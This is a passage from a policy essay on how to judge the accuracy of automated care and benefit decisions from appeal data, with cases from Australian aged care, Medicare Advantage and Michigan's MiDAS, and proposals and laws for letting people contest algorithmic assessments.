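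The Mallee reported 414 review requests from the start of November to 23 January, two of which had been resolved. The Medical Republic reported that a Senate inquiry later heard of about 800 requests, 181 finished reviews and 24 changed decisions. SBS News dates a later total of 989 requests to March, but Rae was still citing 800 on 24 March, so Liao's date of early June is more plausible. Between the Senate figures and June, the department finished another 425 reviews and changed 108 decisions. About 25 per cent of these reviews led to a change, compared with 13 per cent of the first 181. The most likely reason is that withdrawn and invalid requests are the quickest to close, so they came first. This is a reason not to trust early figures from any new appeals system. The June breakdown seems to be the latest one published.

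Most of the 132 changes therefore probably involved wrong answers or new information about the person. Answers can be wrong for many reasons. For example, a department official told the inquiry that about 24 per cent of assessments took place over the phone, where an assessor can't watch the person get out of a chair. The 92 affirmed decisions might all be right, or some might have left people with too low a level even though their answers were accurate.

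The 989 requests also concern decisions by assessment organisations in general, not just funding levels, and the public totals don't show how many were about funding.

#### What the low appeal rate is worth

Rae's figure of 800 requests from 180,000 assessments is less than half a per cent. That total is compatible with very different error rates. If 1 per cent of the assessments were wrong and a fifth of the 1,800 people affected appealed, they would account for 360 of the requests. An error rate of 10 per cent would produce the same 360 if one in fifty of the 18,000 people affected appealed. In both cases, the other 440 requests would come from people with correct results.

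Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, told SBS News that he conservatively put the tool's error rate at up to 1 per cent. This is a guess, as there is no public data on the tool's accuracy. Even that rate would mean errors for up to 1,800 people in the first five months, compared with 132 decisions changed by June. At the top of the scale, he said, someone placed one level too low loses about four hours of care a week.

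Some people who were badly served will never show up in the appeal figures. John Wilson, 91, got a higher funding level than his family expected but a low priority, with a ten-month wait. His daughter wrote several letters to the minister, but these were not requests for review, and a review typically takes 90 days anyway. He died in late April 2026, three weeks before the money came through. In another case, the wife of a man with motor neurone disease told a radio programme that his care had dropped from 14 hours a week to 9.5. Rae replied that budgets can't go backwards, and the interviewer suggested that the same budget now bought less because prices had risen. If so, a reviewer checking the man's funding level would find nothing to correct.

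Critics have a better argument when they compare the tool with the old system, in which people made the decisions. Liao counted 170 review requests in 2024–25, and SBS News counted 178. GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care* reports 524,000 completed assessments that year. That is about one request for every 3,000 assessments, compared with one for every 225 under the new tool, so the rate rose about thirteenfold. The widely repeated figure of "nearly six times" compares the total number of requests in seven months under the new tool with the total in twelve months under the old system.

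A worse tool could explain a jump that large, but so could other changes. The new programme has more funding levels to dispute, the news has been full of stories about the algorithm, and the old total includes many assessments for basic services that people had less reason to dispute. The jump is evidence that people became much less satisfied, which a government ought to care about, but only indirect evidence that more decisions were wrong.

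The reversal rate may soon fall for a reason unrelated to the algorithm. Delegates can now send wrong answers back before they sign a decision, so fewer of the mistakes that reviewers can correct should reach review. If the rate drops to 30 per cent next year, the minister should not present that as an improvement in the formula.

### Four in five denials overturned

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. They require advance approval for many expensive services, such as stays in nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

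Multiplying the last two percentages gives the share of all refusals that an appeal changed:

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

Appeals overturned 9.3 per cent of all the refusals. If every refusal had been appealed, the share overturned would have been at least 9.3 per cent, and about 81 per cent if the additional appeals had succeeded as often as the actual ones. KFF also cautions that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked some document.

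Reversal rates are hard to correct for which cases people choose to appeal, at least with a simple rule of thumb. If only the strongest cases go forward when few people appeal, a low appeal rate should go with a high reversal rate. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, roughly fitted that pattern in 2022. People appealed 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of the time, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent of the time. But among the private insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest reversal rate, 51 per cent, although it is unusual in running its own hospitals.

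A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department gives a better estimate of how often the insurers are wrong. It used a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. In KFF's figures for 2019, 7.5 per cent of refusals were appealed and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so appeals changed about 6 per cent of all refusals. Even if every change corrected a mistake, more than half of the wrong refusals stood. A programme can therefore have a reversal rate of 80 per cent when about one refusal in eight is wrong. The inspector general's sample covers one week and 15 insurers, so it doesn't match KFF's figures exactly, but the comparison is still much more informative than the reversal rate alone.

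These data don't measure the accuracy of any tool. Some insurers use software, including AI, when they review requests, but the data don't separate refusals made with software from those staff made unaided. They also don't break refusals down by type of service.

#### The "90% error rate"

In November 2023 the estates of two former patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors thought necessary. They also allege that the program has a 90 per cent error rate, a figure that has been widely quoted.

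The plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. That is a reversal rate (R), but they present it as the tool's error rate (e). They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The known mistakes would then be 0.18 per cent of all refusals, and the true error rate could be nearly anything above that, because the other 9,980 refusals went unchecked. The low appeal rate is a good argument that appeals don't protect many people, but it also means that the reversal rate is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

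UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for its staff. If that is right, the 90 per cent figure is not a reversal rate for the program. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two contract-based claims to proceed, because the plan documents had promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. He did not test the 90 per cent figure, since he was ruling on which claims could go ahead.

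Reversal rates can also become less informative once money depends on them. KFF mentions proposals in Congress to penalise insurers whose refusals are too often overturned on appeal. An insurer could avoid the penalty by refusing fewer sound requests, as the sponsors intend, or by rejecting more appeals.

### Checking cases that nobody appealed

An agency can avoid these problems by reviewing every case, or a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Then a₁ and a₀ drop out of the calculation.

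From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud, and for nearly two years the software accused many people with no human check. The agency did not review these 22,427 accusations until later, when it found that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were wrong. This is a real error rate among the people accused, unlike the 90 per cent in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, but it leaves out any fraud that the software missed.

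Lawyers for the accused traced some of the false findings to averaging. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in every week of her claim. The error is in the formula, so it would produce the same false accusation for everybody with the same work pattern. Many people accused this way never appealed, often because the agency had sent its notices to online accounts they no longer checked.

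The agency also reviewed about 31,000 fraud accusations in which its staff had played some part, and found about 44 per cent of them wrong. This was about half the error rate for accusations made without staff, but the difference may not be due to human involvement, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. An error rate of 44 per cent is also weak evidence that staff oversight worked well.

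In a smaller example, Australia's unemployment system automatically cancelled the payments of people who had supposedly failed to meet obligations such as looking for work. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman found 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. The software had not been updated to reflect a change in the law. A jobseeker whose payment stops can hardly be expected to discover this, and a tribunal hearing one appeal sees only one cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) calls for agencies to keep testing such systems against law and policy.

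Nobody, including the Ombudsman, has yet done this for the accuracy of the aged care algorithm. The national auditor, ANAO, lists the system as a possible audit subject in *Aged care single assessment system*.

#### Random review can go wrong too

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides American veterans' disability appeals, had staff lawyers review about 5 per cent of its draft decisions so that judges could fix any errors they found before the decisions went out. Because the drafts were chosen at random, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus, could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions directly. It found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above or how often that court reversed the Board.

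The Board was meanwhile reporting accuracy above 90 per cent, while the court was sending back most of the cases that reached it. Part of that gap arises because veterans with strong cases are more likely to go to court. But the researchers also found from internal records that the review programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the programme's results to measure its own performance, and reviewers flagged only a narrow class of errors, which kept the accuracy figure high. People made the decisions under review, but an agency reviewing a tool would also be tempted to define errors narrowly. Even if files were selected at random, someone would still have to decide what counts as an error.

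For a home-care tool, a reviewer who only checks whether the nurse's ratings were entered correctly will miss the wrong memory weight and the night seizures, as would a hearing officer who cannot question the tool. A better review would send a second assessor to visit the person without seeing the first result, record how many hours she needs and why, and then compare the two results. Sending two such assessors to a few of the same people would show how much of the difference is ordinary disagreement between assessors.

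This needn't cost much. If 10 per cent of awards are wrong, the standard error from a random sample of 400 is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.015

so the agency would usually get an estimate between 7 and 13 per cent. An Australian assessment takes up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic. Four hundred of them would take at most 1,200 hours of assessors' time, less than one full-time job for a year. The sample would have to be larger to say anything useful about rare conditions.

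### What an agency should publish

Since January 2026, American rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to post the shares of requests that they approve, refuse and approve after appeal, KFF notes. That is more than most agencies with home-care formulas offer, but it would not be enough to judge a tool. An agency that relies on one should publish, every year:

- how many decisions the tool determined, separately from those that staff made themselves
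- how many people appealed, and how many appeals ended in withdrawal, a concession before the hearing, rejection without a decision, the person's death, a win or a loss, in categories that add up to the total
- the reason for each change, separating wrong answers, mistakes in the formula, facts the tool left out, new evidence and the agency's failure to send a witness
- whether the reviewer had the power to depart from the output
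- the error rate in a random sample that includes people who did not appeal, with the definition of an error

The third item would have settled much of the Australian argument. If 120 of the 132 changes came from wrong answers, the department should look at how it trains assessors, and the figures don't support the algorithm. The fourth item takes only one sentence, and readers need it to interpret a low reversal rate.

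With the last item, an agency could also fill in the part of the formula that appeal records leave blank. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions, and the random sample suggests that 10,000 are wrong. It gets 1,000 appeals, and a careful look at those files finds that 500 concern wrong decisions. Then

a₁ = 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%

and a₀ is 500 out of 90,000, or about 0.6 per cent. People with a wrong decision are nine times as likely to appeal as people with a right one, which is fairly encouraging. But 95 per cent of them still don't, and the agency now has an estimate of how many there are: about 9,500.

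## Designs that let a person challenge an assessment

An agency can learn from a random sample that about 10,000 of its awards are wrong without learning which ones. Many of the people living on those awards could help find the errors. A tool is contestable if the affected person can find an error, challenge it and have it corrected, whether the error is a wrong answer, a wrong weight or a fact that the tool leaves out.

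### Why an explanation is not enough

Transparency means people can get information about a tool, and an explanation gives the reasons for one result. Human oversight means an official watches the tool or approves its results. Ms A could have all three and still have no way to change her 14 hours. Her state might publish the weights, send her a clear letter about her total of 10, and have an officer sign a decision that the law forbids the officer to change.

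*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. A person may not know the reason for her result, or may know it but be unable to check it. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it. She may get a hearing with no clear standard for winning, or win and find that nothing changes. Most work on explaining algorithms addresses only the first problem. Idaho's old home-care appeals had three of the others, because the state kept the test booklet out of hearings, left "health and safety" undefined and gave hearing officers no power to change a budget.

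Computer scientists have paid more attention to "recourse", which means telling someone what she could change about herself to get a better result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the decision was right. For example, a bank tells an applicant to pay off a loan, and approves her once she does. Recourse is close to absurd in home care, where it would mean telling Ms A that she can have ten more hours if she gets worse at bathing. But the same information could help her challenge the assessment if her bathing was already worse than the nurse recorded.

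Freiesleben and his co-authors describe three kinds of evidence that should change a decision-maker's mind by its own standards. The first is wrong information about the person, which is an input error. The second is neglected evidence that would overturn the result, which is close to poor fit. The third is "predictive multiplicity", in which several models fit the past data equally well but disagree about this person. If three of five equally good models would give Ms A 24 hours, and the agency happens to use one of the two that give 14, it has little reason to insist on 14. A mistyped memory weight doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Their definition of a correct decision also assumes a hidden fact, such as whether a student cheated, but Ms A's need for care may not have one true value.

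### Four proposals from 2021 to 2024

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. They sort such rights along two lines, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. A legislator can spell out the details in advance or grant a general right and leave the details to others. The right can also cover procedure alone, or include the grounds on which a person should win. For Ms A, the four combinations might look like this:

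| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | She has 60 days to appeal and gets a decision within 90 | The same deadlines, and she wins if she proves a medical need that the tool ignores |
| General right | She may contest her hours | She may contest hours that do not meet her needs |

The federal Medicaid hearing rules mostly belong in the top left box. They set many deadlines and give people rights to question evidence, but they contain no test for when a formula's answer is wrong.

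In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the submissions. Most submitters wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, usually with a human reviewer. Some also wanted people to be able to challenge a tool's design or bring claims as a group. The Law Council of Australia wrote that "there can be no proper form of contestability without enforceability". Its concern proved justified in 2025, when the government introduced an aged care algorithm whose result neither officials nor reviewers may change.

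The same three researchers, in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), turn features of Australian administrative law into questions for designers. They ask, for example, whether an algorithm that carries out the review will just repeat its first answer. They also warn that individual appeals may miss faults affecting everyone, which an audit might catch.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) groups ideas from earlier research into five features of a system and six practices for developing it. One idea is to run every case through a second system outside the agency's control and send any disagreement between the two to a person. A second system built from a published rule with the right memory weight would catch the programmer's mistake in Ms A's tool, but it would miss the seizures if both systems used the same questionnaire. The paper describes its framework as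 preliminary and in need of testing.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) is the most practical of the four. It makes 17 recommendations, written after a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. Under these, an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, so it has to keep old versions of the tool. A person with a right to contest a decision must be able to raise legally relevant facts that the tool leaves out. Contractors may not use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Agencies should also consider not using a tool at all, and plan how they would stop using one.

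Landau and her co-authors wanted binding federal standards that would build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also suggested treating a high rate of challenges as a sign of possible flaws, which is sensible as long as nobody takes a low rate to mean there are none.

### Decisions laid out as arguments

Some researchers want to build decisions from arguments that people can challenge. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues for this approach in general, and notes that the usual standards for explainable systems don't require anyone to correct a fault that an explanation exposes.

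*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system built to suggest treatments for a brain tumour. Its design shows how a person could challenge an assessment. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1, and states which patients the argument applies to. For each case, the program drops the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest with a fixed formula.

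Here is the same formula applied to Ms A. The claim "she should have 24 hours" starts at 0.5. Her trouble with bathing supports it with strength 0.4 and her poor memory with 0.3. The combined support is

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.58

The fact that her sister lives nearby counts against the claim with strength 0.6. That is slightly more than the support, so the claim falls to

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.58) = 0.49

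At her hearing, Ms A adds an argument that people with night seizures need somebody in the house, and the officer gives it 0.7. The support rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.874, and the claim to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.874 − 0.6) ≈ 0.64

If the officer adds the new argument to the general set, it will also apply to the next applicant with night seizures. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability. In earlier systems of this kind, a correction changed only the case in which someone made it.

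ArgEval was tested on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. Its best version matched the expected recommendation 88 per cent of the time, about the same as asking a language model directly, but the figure for another version was only 44 per cent. It was intended for doctors, and nobody seems to have tried the approach on benefits decisions.

If an agency did, Ms A could reasonably ask why her sister counts for 0.6, and the agency would have to answer that a language model estimated it. An officer who changes the shared arguments is also changing the rule for everyone, which an agency is supposed to do in public. It might therefore work better if the officer proposed the change and the agency had to answer within a fixed time.

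### A notice that names the deciding answers

Ms A's present letter states only her number of hours. A better letter would also state that she scored 10 points and that one more point for either bathing or mobility would have given her 24 hours. She would then know to bring her sister as a witness.

This takes very little computation. With 57 questions, as in Missouri, the agency's software would rerun the case 57 times to find each answer that would change the result if it were one step higher. Checking every pair of answers would take another 1,596 runs, but it could reveal two mistakes that change the result only when both are corrected. The letter could list the few most important answers and include instructions for getting the rest.

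A notice like this directs people only to the mistakes the agency has thought of. Ms A reads about bathing, gets her extra ten hours and never mentions her seizures. The notice should therefore include the full list of questions and invite her to report any need they don't cover. A good test, from Landau and colleagues, is whether she can tell from the notice what she would have to present.

### A copy of the tool that anyone in the case can run

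Stewart proposes giving people a right to enter changed answers into a system and see whether the result changes, without first filing a lawsuit. This mainly helps when the weights are secret or too complicated to use by hand. Ms A and the hearing officer would use the version that produced her award, and the hearing record would include each run.

Missouri already has something close to this. The state published its home-care eligibility formula, according to a guide for advocates from the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project of three advocacy groups. The *HCBS PreScreen Instructions* describe a spreadsheet that scores a person under that formula before the state's assessor does. If the assessor later finds the person ineligible, she can compare the assessor's answers with the earlier set. The spreadsheet costs almost nothing to run, but it depends on the state continuing to publish each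 version of the formula.

Vendors may object that reruns reveal their secrets, which is true for a small tool. Ms A's tool has only 64 combinations of answers, so 64 runs would reveal the whole table. Stewart's promise that people can test a tool without learning its internals holds better for a large model. But a 64-row table that determines how much care people get ought to be public anyway.

A rerun can also reveal a fault in the tool without showing that the person's own result is wrong. Suppose that raising Ms A's mobility rating from 1 to 2 reduced her hours. That would suggest a fault in the tool, but the fault might lie in how it treats people who score 2, and her 14 hours could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues make this point about several popular explanation methods, which can show that a model errs somewhere near a person's case but not that it erred in that case.

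### Power to depart from the output, with reasons

When a person's answers are correct but the tool ignores their need, only an override can help. The officer should be able to add hours when the person proves a relevant fact that the questionnaire doesn't cover. The officer should also have to state the fact, the evidence for it and how many hours it justifies. The bill that the Australian Senate passed in July 2026 would restore a broadly similar power to aged care officials.

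This is probably the most expensive component. If 40 out of 1,000 people who appeal prove such a fact and each gets ten more hours of care a week, at $23 an hour, the state pays about $480,000 more a year. If the statute entitles people to care according to need, that money would pay for care they are already owed.

The best objection is Green's, that overrides often make a tool's results worse. Requiring a new, proven fact should exclude many bad overrides, but the officer still has to decide how many hours to add. A neurologist's letter can establish that Ms A has seizures three nights a week, but not whether she needs a paid carer every night or an alarm and a neighbour. Written reasons at least let another officer, or a court, check how the first officer used the letter to decide the number of hours.

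### Somebody who can answer questions about the tool

Ms A can't afford an expert, and the agency's representative may know nothing about the formula. The hearing office could employ a neutral expert with access to the code, design notes and test data to answer written questions from either side. If the expert cost $200,000 a year and the office held 4,000 hearings a year, the expense would be $50 a hearing. An answer about the memory weight could be reused in every later case that raised the same question.

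Finding the expert may be hard. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that people challenging AI systems have trouble getting access to them and testing how they behave, and that independent experts are increasingly scarce. The best-qualified experts may be the vendor's former employees, who may also be the least neutral.

A more serious worry is that officers who used to defer to the tool will defer to the expert instead. To reduce this risk, both sides should be able to see and reply to all of the expert's answers. Landau and colleagues recommend training administrative law judges to recognise the risks of automated systems, which would also help, provided the judges are not expected to read code.

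### A separate case against the tool itself

An officer hearing a dispute about one person's hours is poorly equipped to judge whether a formula is sound. Medicare's process for challenging a local coverage policy shows how a separate case about the formula could work. A patient who needs a treatment that the policy excludes brings the case before an administrative law judge, who starts with the record that Medicare's contractor based the policy on. If that record doesn't adequately support the policy, the judge must allow both sides to obtain documents and present evidence, and may consult clinical experts. The judge defers to the contractor's findings only if they are reasonable. If the judge rejects the policy, the contractor must reconsider the patient's claim without it and stop applying it to later claims.

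For a home-care tool, the record would be the design notes, the data behind the weights and any tests. This would shift much of the burden onto the agency, which would have to produce the documents that Ms A can't find. Idaho's budget tool would have had trouble at the first step, because it had only 733 usable records and no regular checks.

However, few people who need care this month will want to start a case about a formula. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore proposes forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues read made similar suggestions, and the Victorian information commissioner's office proposed letting people contest an algorithm that might affect them in future. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that one-off challenges change little in the long run unless organisations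 keep the evidence and tools for the next case. A disability rights group could keep them much better than Ms A could.

The reasonableness test limits the risk that every budget decision will turn into a trial about the formula, which the state may fear. A memory weight of 1 would probably survive the test, even if it is harsh, if the agency chose it deliberately and had some evidence for it, but it would fail if a programmer had mistyped it. Ms A's own appeal should continue during any case about the whole tool, because that case could take years.

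### Correcting everyone a formula error has affected

A successful challenge to a Medicare policy affects the winner's own claim and later claims, but it does not reopen other people's earlier claims that the policy wrongly excluded. This limit would work poorly for a home-care formula, because most people assigned the wrong number of hours never appeal.

If the agency has kept people's answers, it can run every file through the old and the corrected formula and list the people whose hours differ. Correcting the memory weight in Ms A's tool changes the result for 20 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, always upwards by one band. The computing would take minutes. Most of the cost would be the extra hours of care and any compensation for the care people went without.

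The strongest objection is that correcting a weight that was too high takes hours of care away from people who did nothing wrong and may have arranged their lives around those hours. The agency could raise awards at once and reduce them only at the next assessment, with the usual notice and right to a hearing. This costs more and leaves some people with more care than their neighbours for a while, but nobody loses hours immediately because someone else won an appeal.

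### Ms A's three errors under the full design

Each component deals with different parts of Ms A's problem:

| Component | Wrong bathing rating | Wrong memory weight | Night seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better notice | Shows that one point is worth ten hours | Reveals it only if she knows the intended weight | Prompts her to mention them |
| Rerun | Confirms the 24 hours | Shows that memory counts for little | Nothing |
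| Power to depart | Not needed | Could help her alone | Adds hours |
| Neutral expert | Nothing | Finds that the agency meant 3 | Confirms that the bands don't allow for them |
| Case against the tool | Nothing | Corrects the weight | Could force a new question |
| Correction of everyone | Nothing | Corrects the other awards | Helps others only once there is a new question |

Ms A reads the notice, brings her sister, and gets her bathing rating changed to 2. Her total rises to 14 and her hours to 24. She then asks for the calculation to be rerun with her memory rating set to 0. The total falls only to 11, which still gives 24 hours, so the officer asks the expert whether the most severe memory problem is supposed to make no difference. The expert finds a design note that gives memory a weight of 3.

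Meanwhile, the officer accepts the neurologist's letter and adds eight hours for the nights, for a total of 32. A year later a disability rights group wins its case about the memory weight, and the formula gives Ms A 36 hours. She should now have 44, because the officer wrote that the extra eight were for night seizures, which the new weight doesn't cover. If the officer had written only that 24 hours seemed too few, nobody could tell whether the eight hours and the new weight covered the same need, and so whether she should have 36 hours or 44.

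### What user studies have measured

Most of these designs rest on argument rather than empirical evidence. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), who include Alfrink, observe in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that the frameworks by Lyons's and Alfrink's teams had no empirical grounding. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine being flagged for illegal holiday letting by an algorithm that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. The participants wanted to discuss what the information meant with officials and outside advisers, to get support from the city and from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what.

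These findings are useful to anyone who thinks a better letter will be enough. But the participants were not challenging real decisions, and people who rent out homes in Amsterdam may find it easier to appeal than people who need help bathing do.

Other studies stop even earlier, before a working system exists. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), researchers made a video of an imaginary city camera car that residents could challenge, and interviewed civil servants about the obstacles. Some experiments have found that the chance to contest a decision affects how fair people think it is, but an agency could improve people's impressions without correcting any awards.

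In Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithms, people who had some access to the evidence won or settled favourably in 101 of 109 finished cases (93 per cent), while those with no access did so in one of 11. Stewart warns that this almost certainly reflects which disputes reach the courts. The way of sorting cases adds to the problem, because in doubtful cases Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and those plaintiffs probably had a better case to begin with. One person coded all the cases, and 17 of the 28 disputes without access were still going on.

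No published trial seems to have tested whether a better notice, a rerun or a neutral expert helps people win appeals they ought to win. An agency could test notices quite easily by sending the new letter to a random half of its applicants and counting how many errors each group gets corrected. If the old letter led to 5 corrections per 1,000 people and the new one to 15, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would produce 50 corrections with the old letter and 150 with the new one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

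### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an officer bound by the tool's output would not qualify. The reviewer must also consider all relevant information, including anything the person adds.

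Agencies can't easily avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the result. The authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

The EU AI Act sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output. A related article requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not a new right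 of appeal.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 14, and negotiators appear to have settled on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The proposal did not change the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so that article's original date may stand. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those is in the postponed part, so it is arguable whether anyone can use the article yet. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A hand-written point scale like Ms A's can do just as much harm, but it would probably fall outside the Act.

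In the United States, the federal budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. It gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, trained staff, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies' own use of AI, so it gives Ms A no claim against her state's Medicaid agency.

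Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to her situation. After an adverse decision, it would have required reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. But it applied to those "doing business" in the state, which may not describe a Medicaid agency. Lawmakers delayed it from February to June 2026, then appear to have replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Given these changes, anyone relying on the law should check the current statute first.

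None of these laws expressly requires a rerun, a neutral expert or corrections for everyone affected by a formula error. To get those, Ms A would have to rely on the older law of fair hearings or persuade her state to write them into its contract with the vendor.
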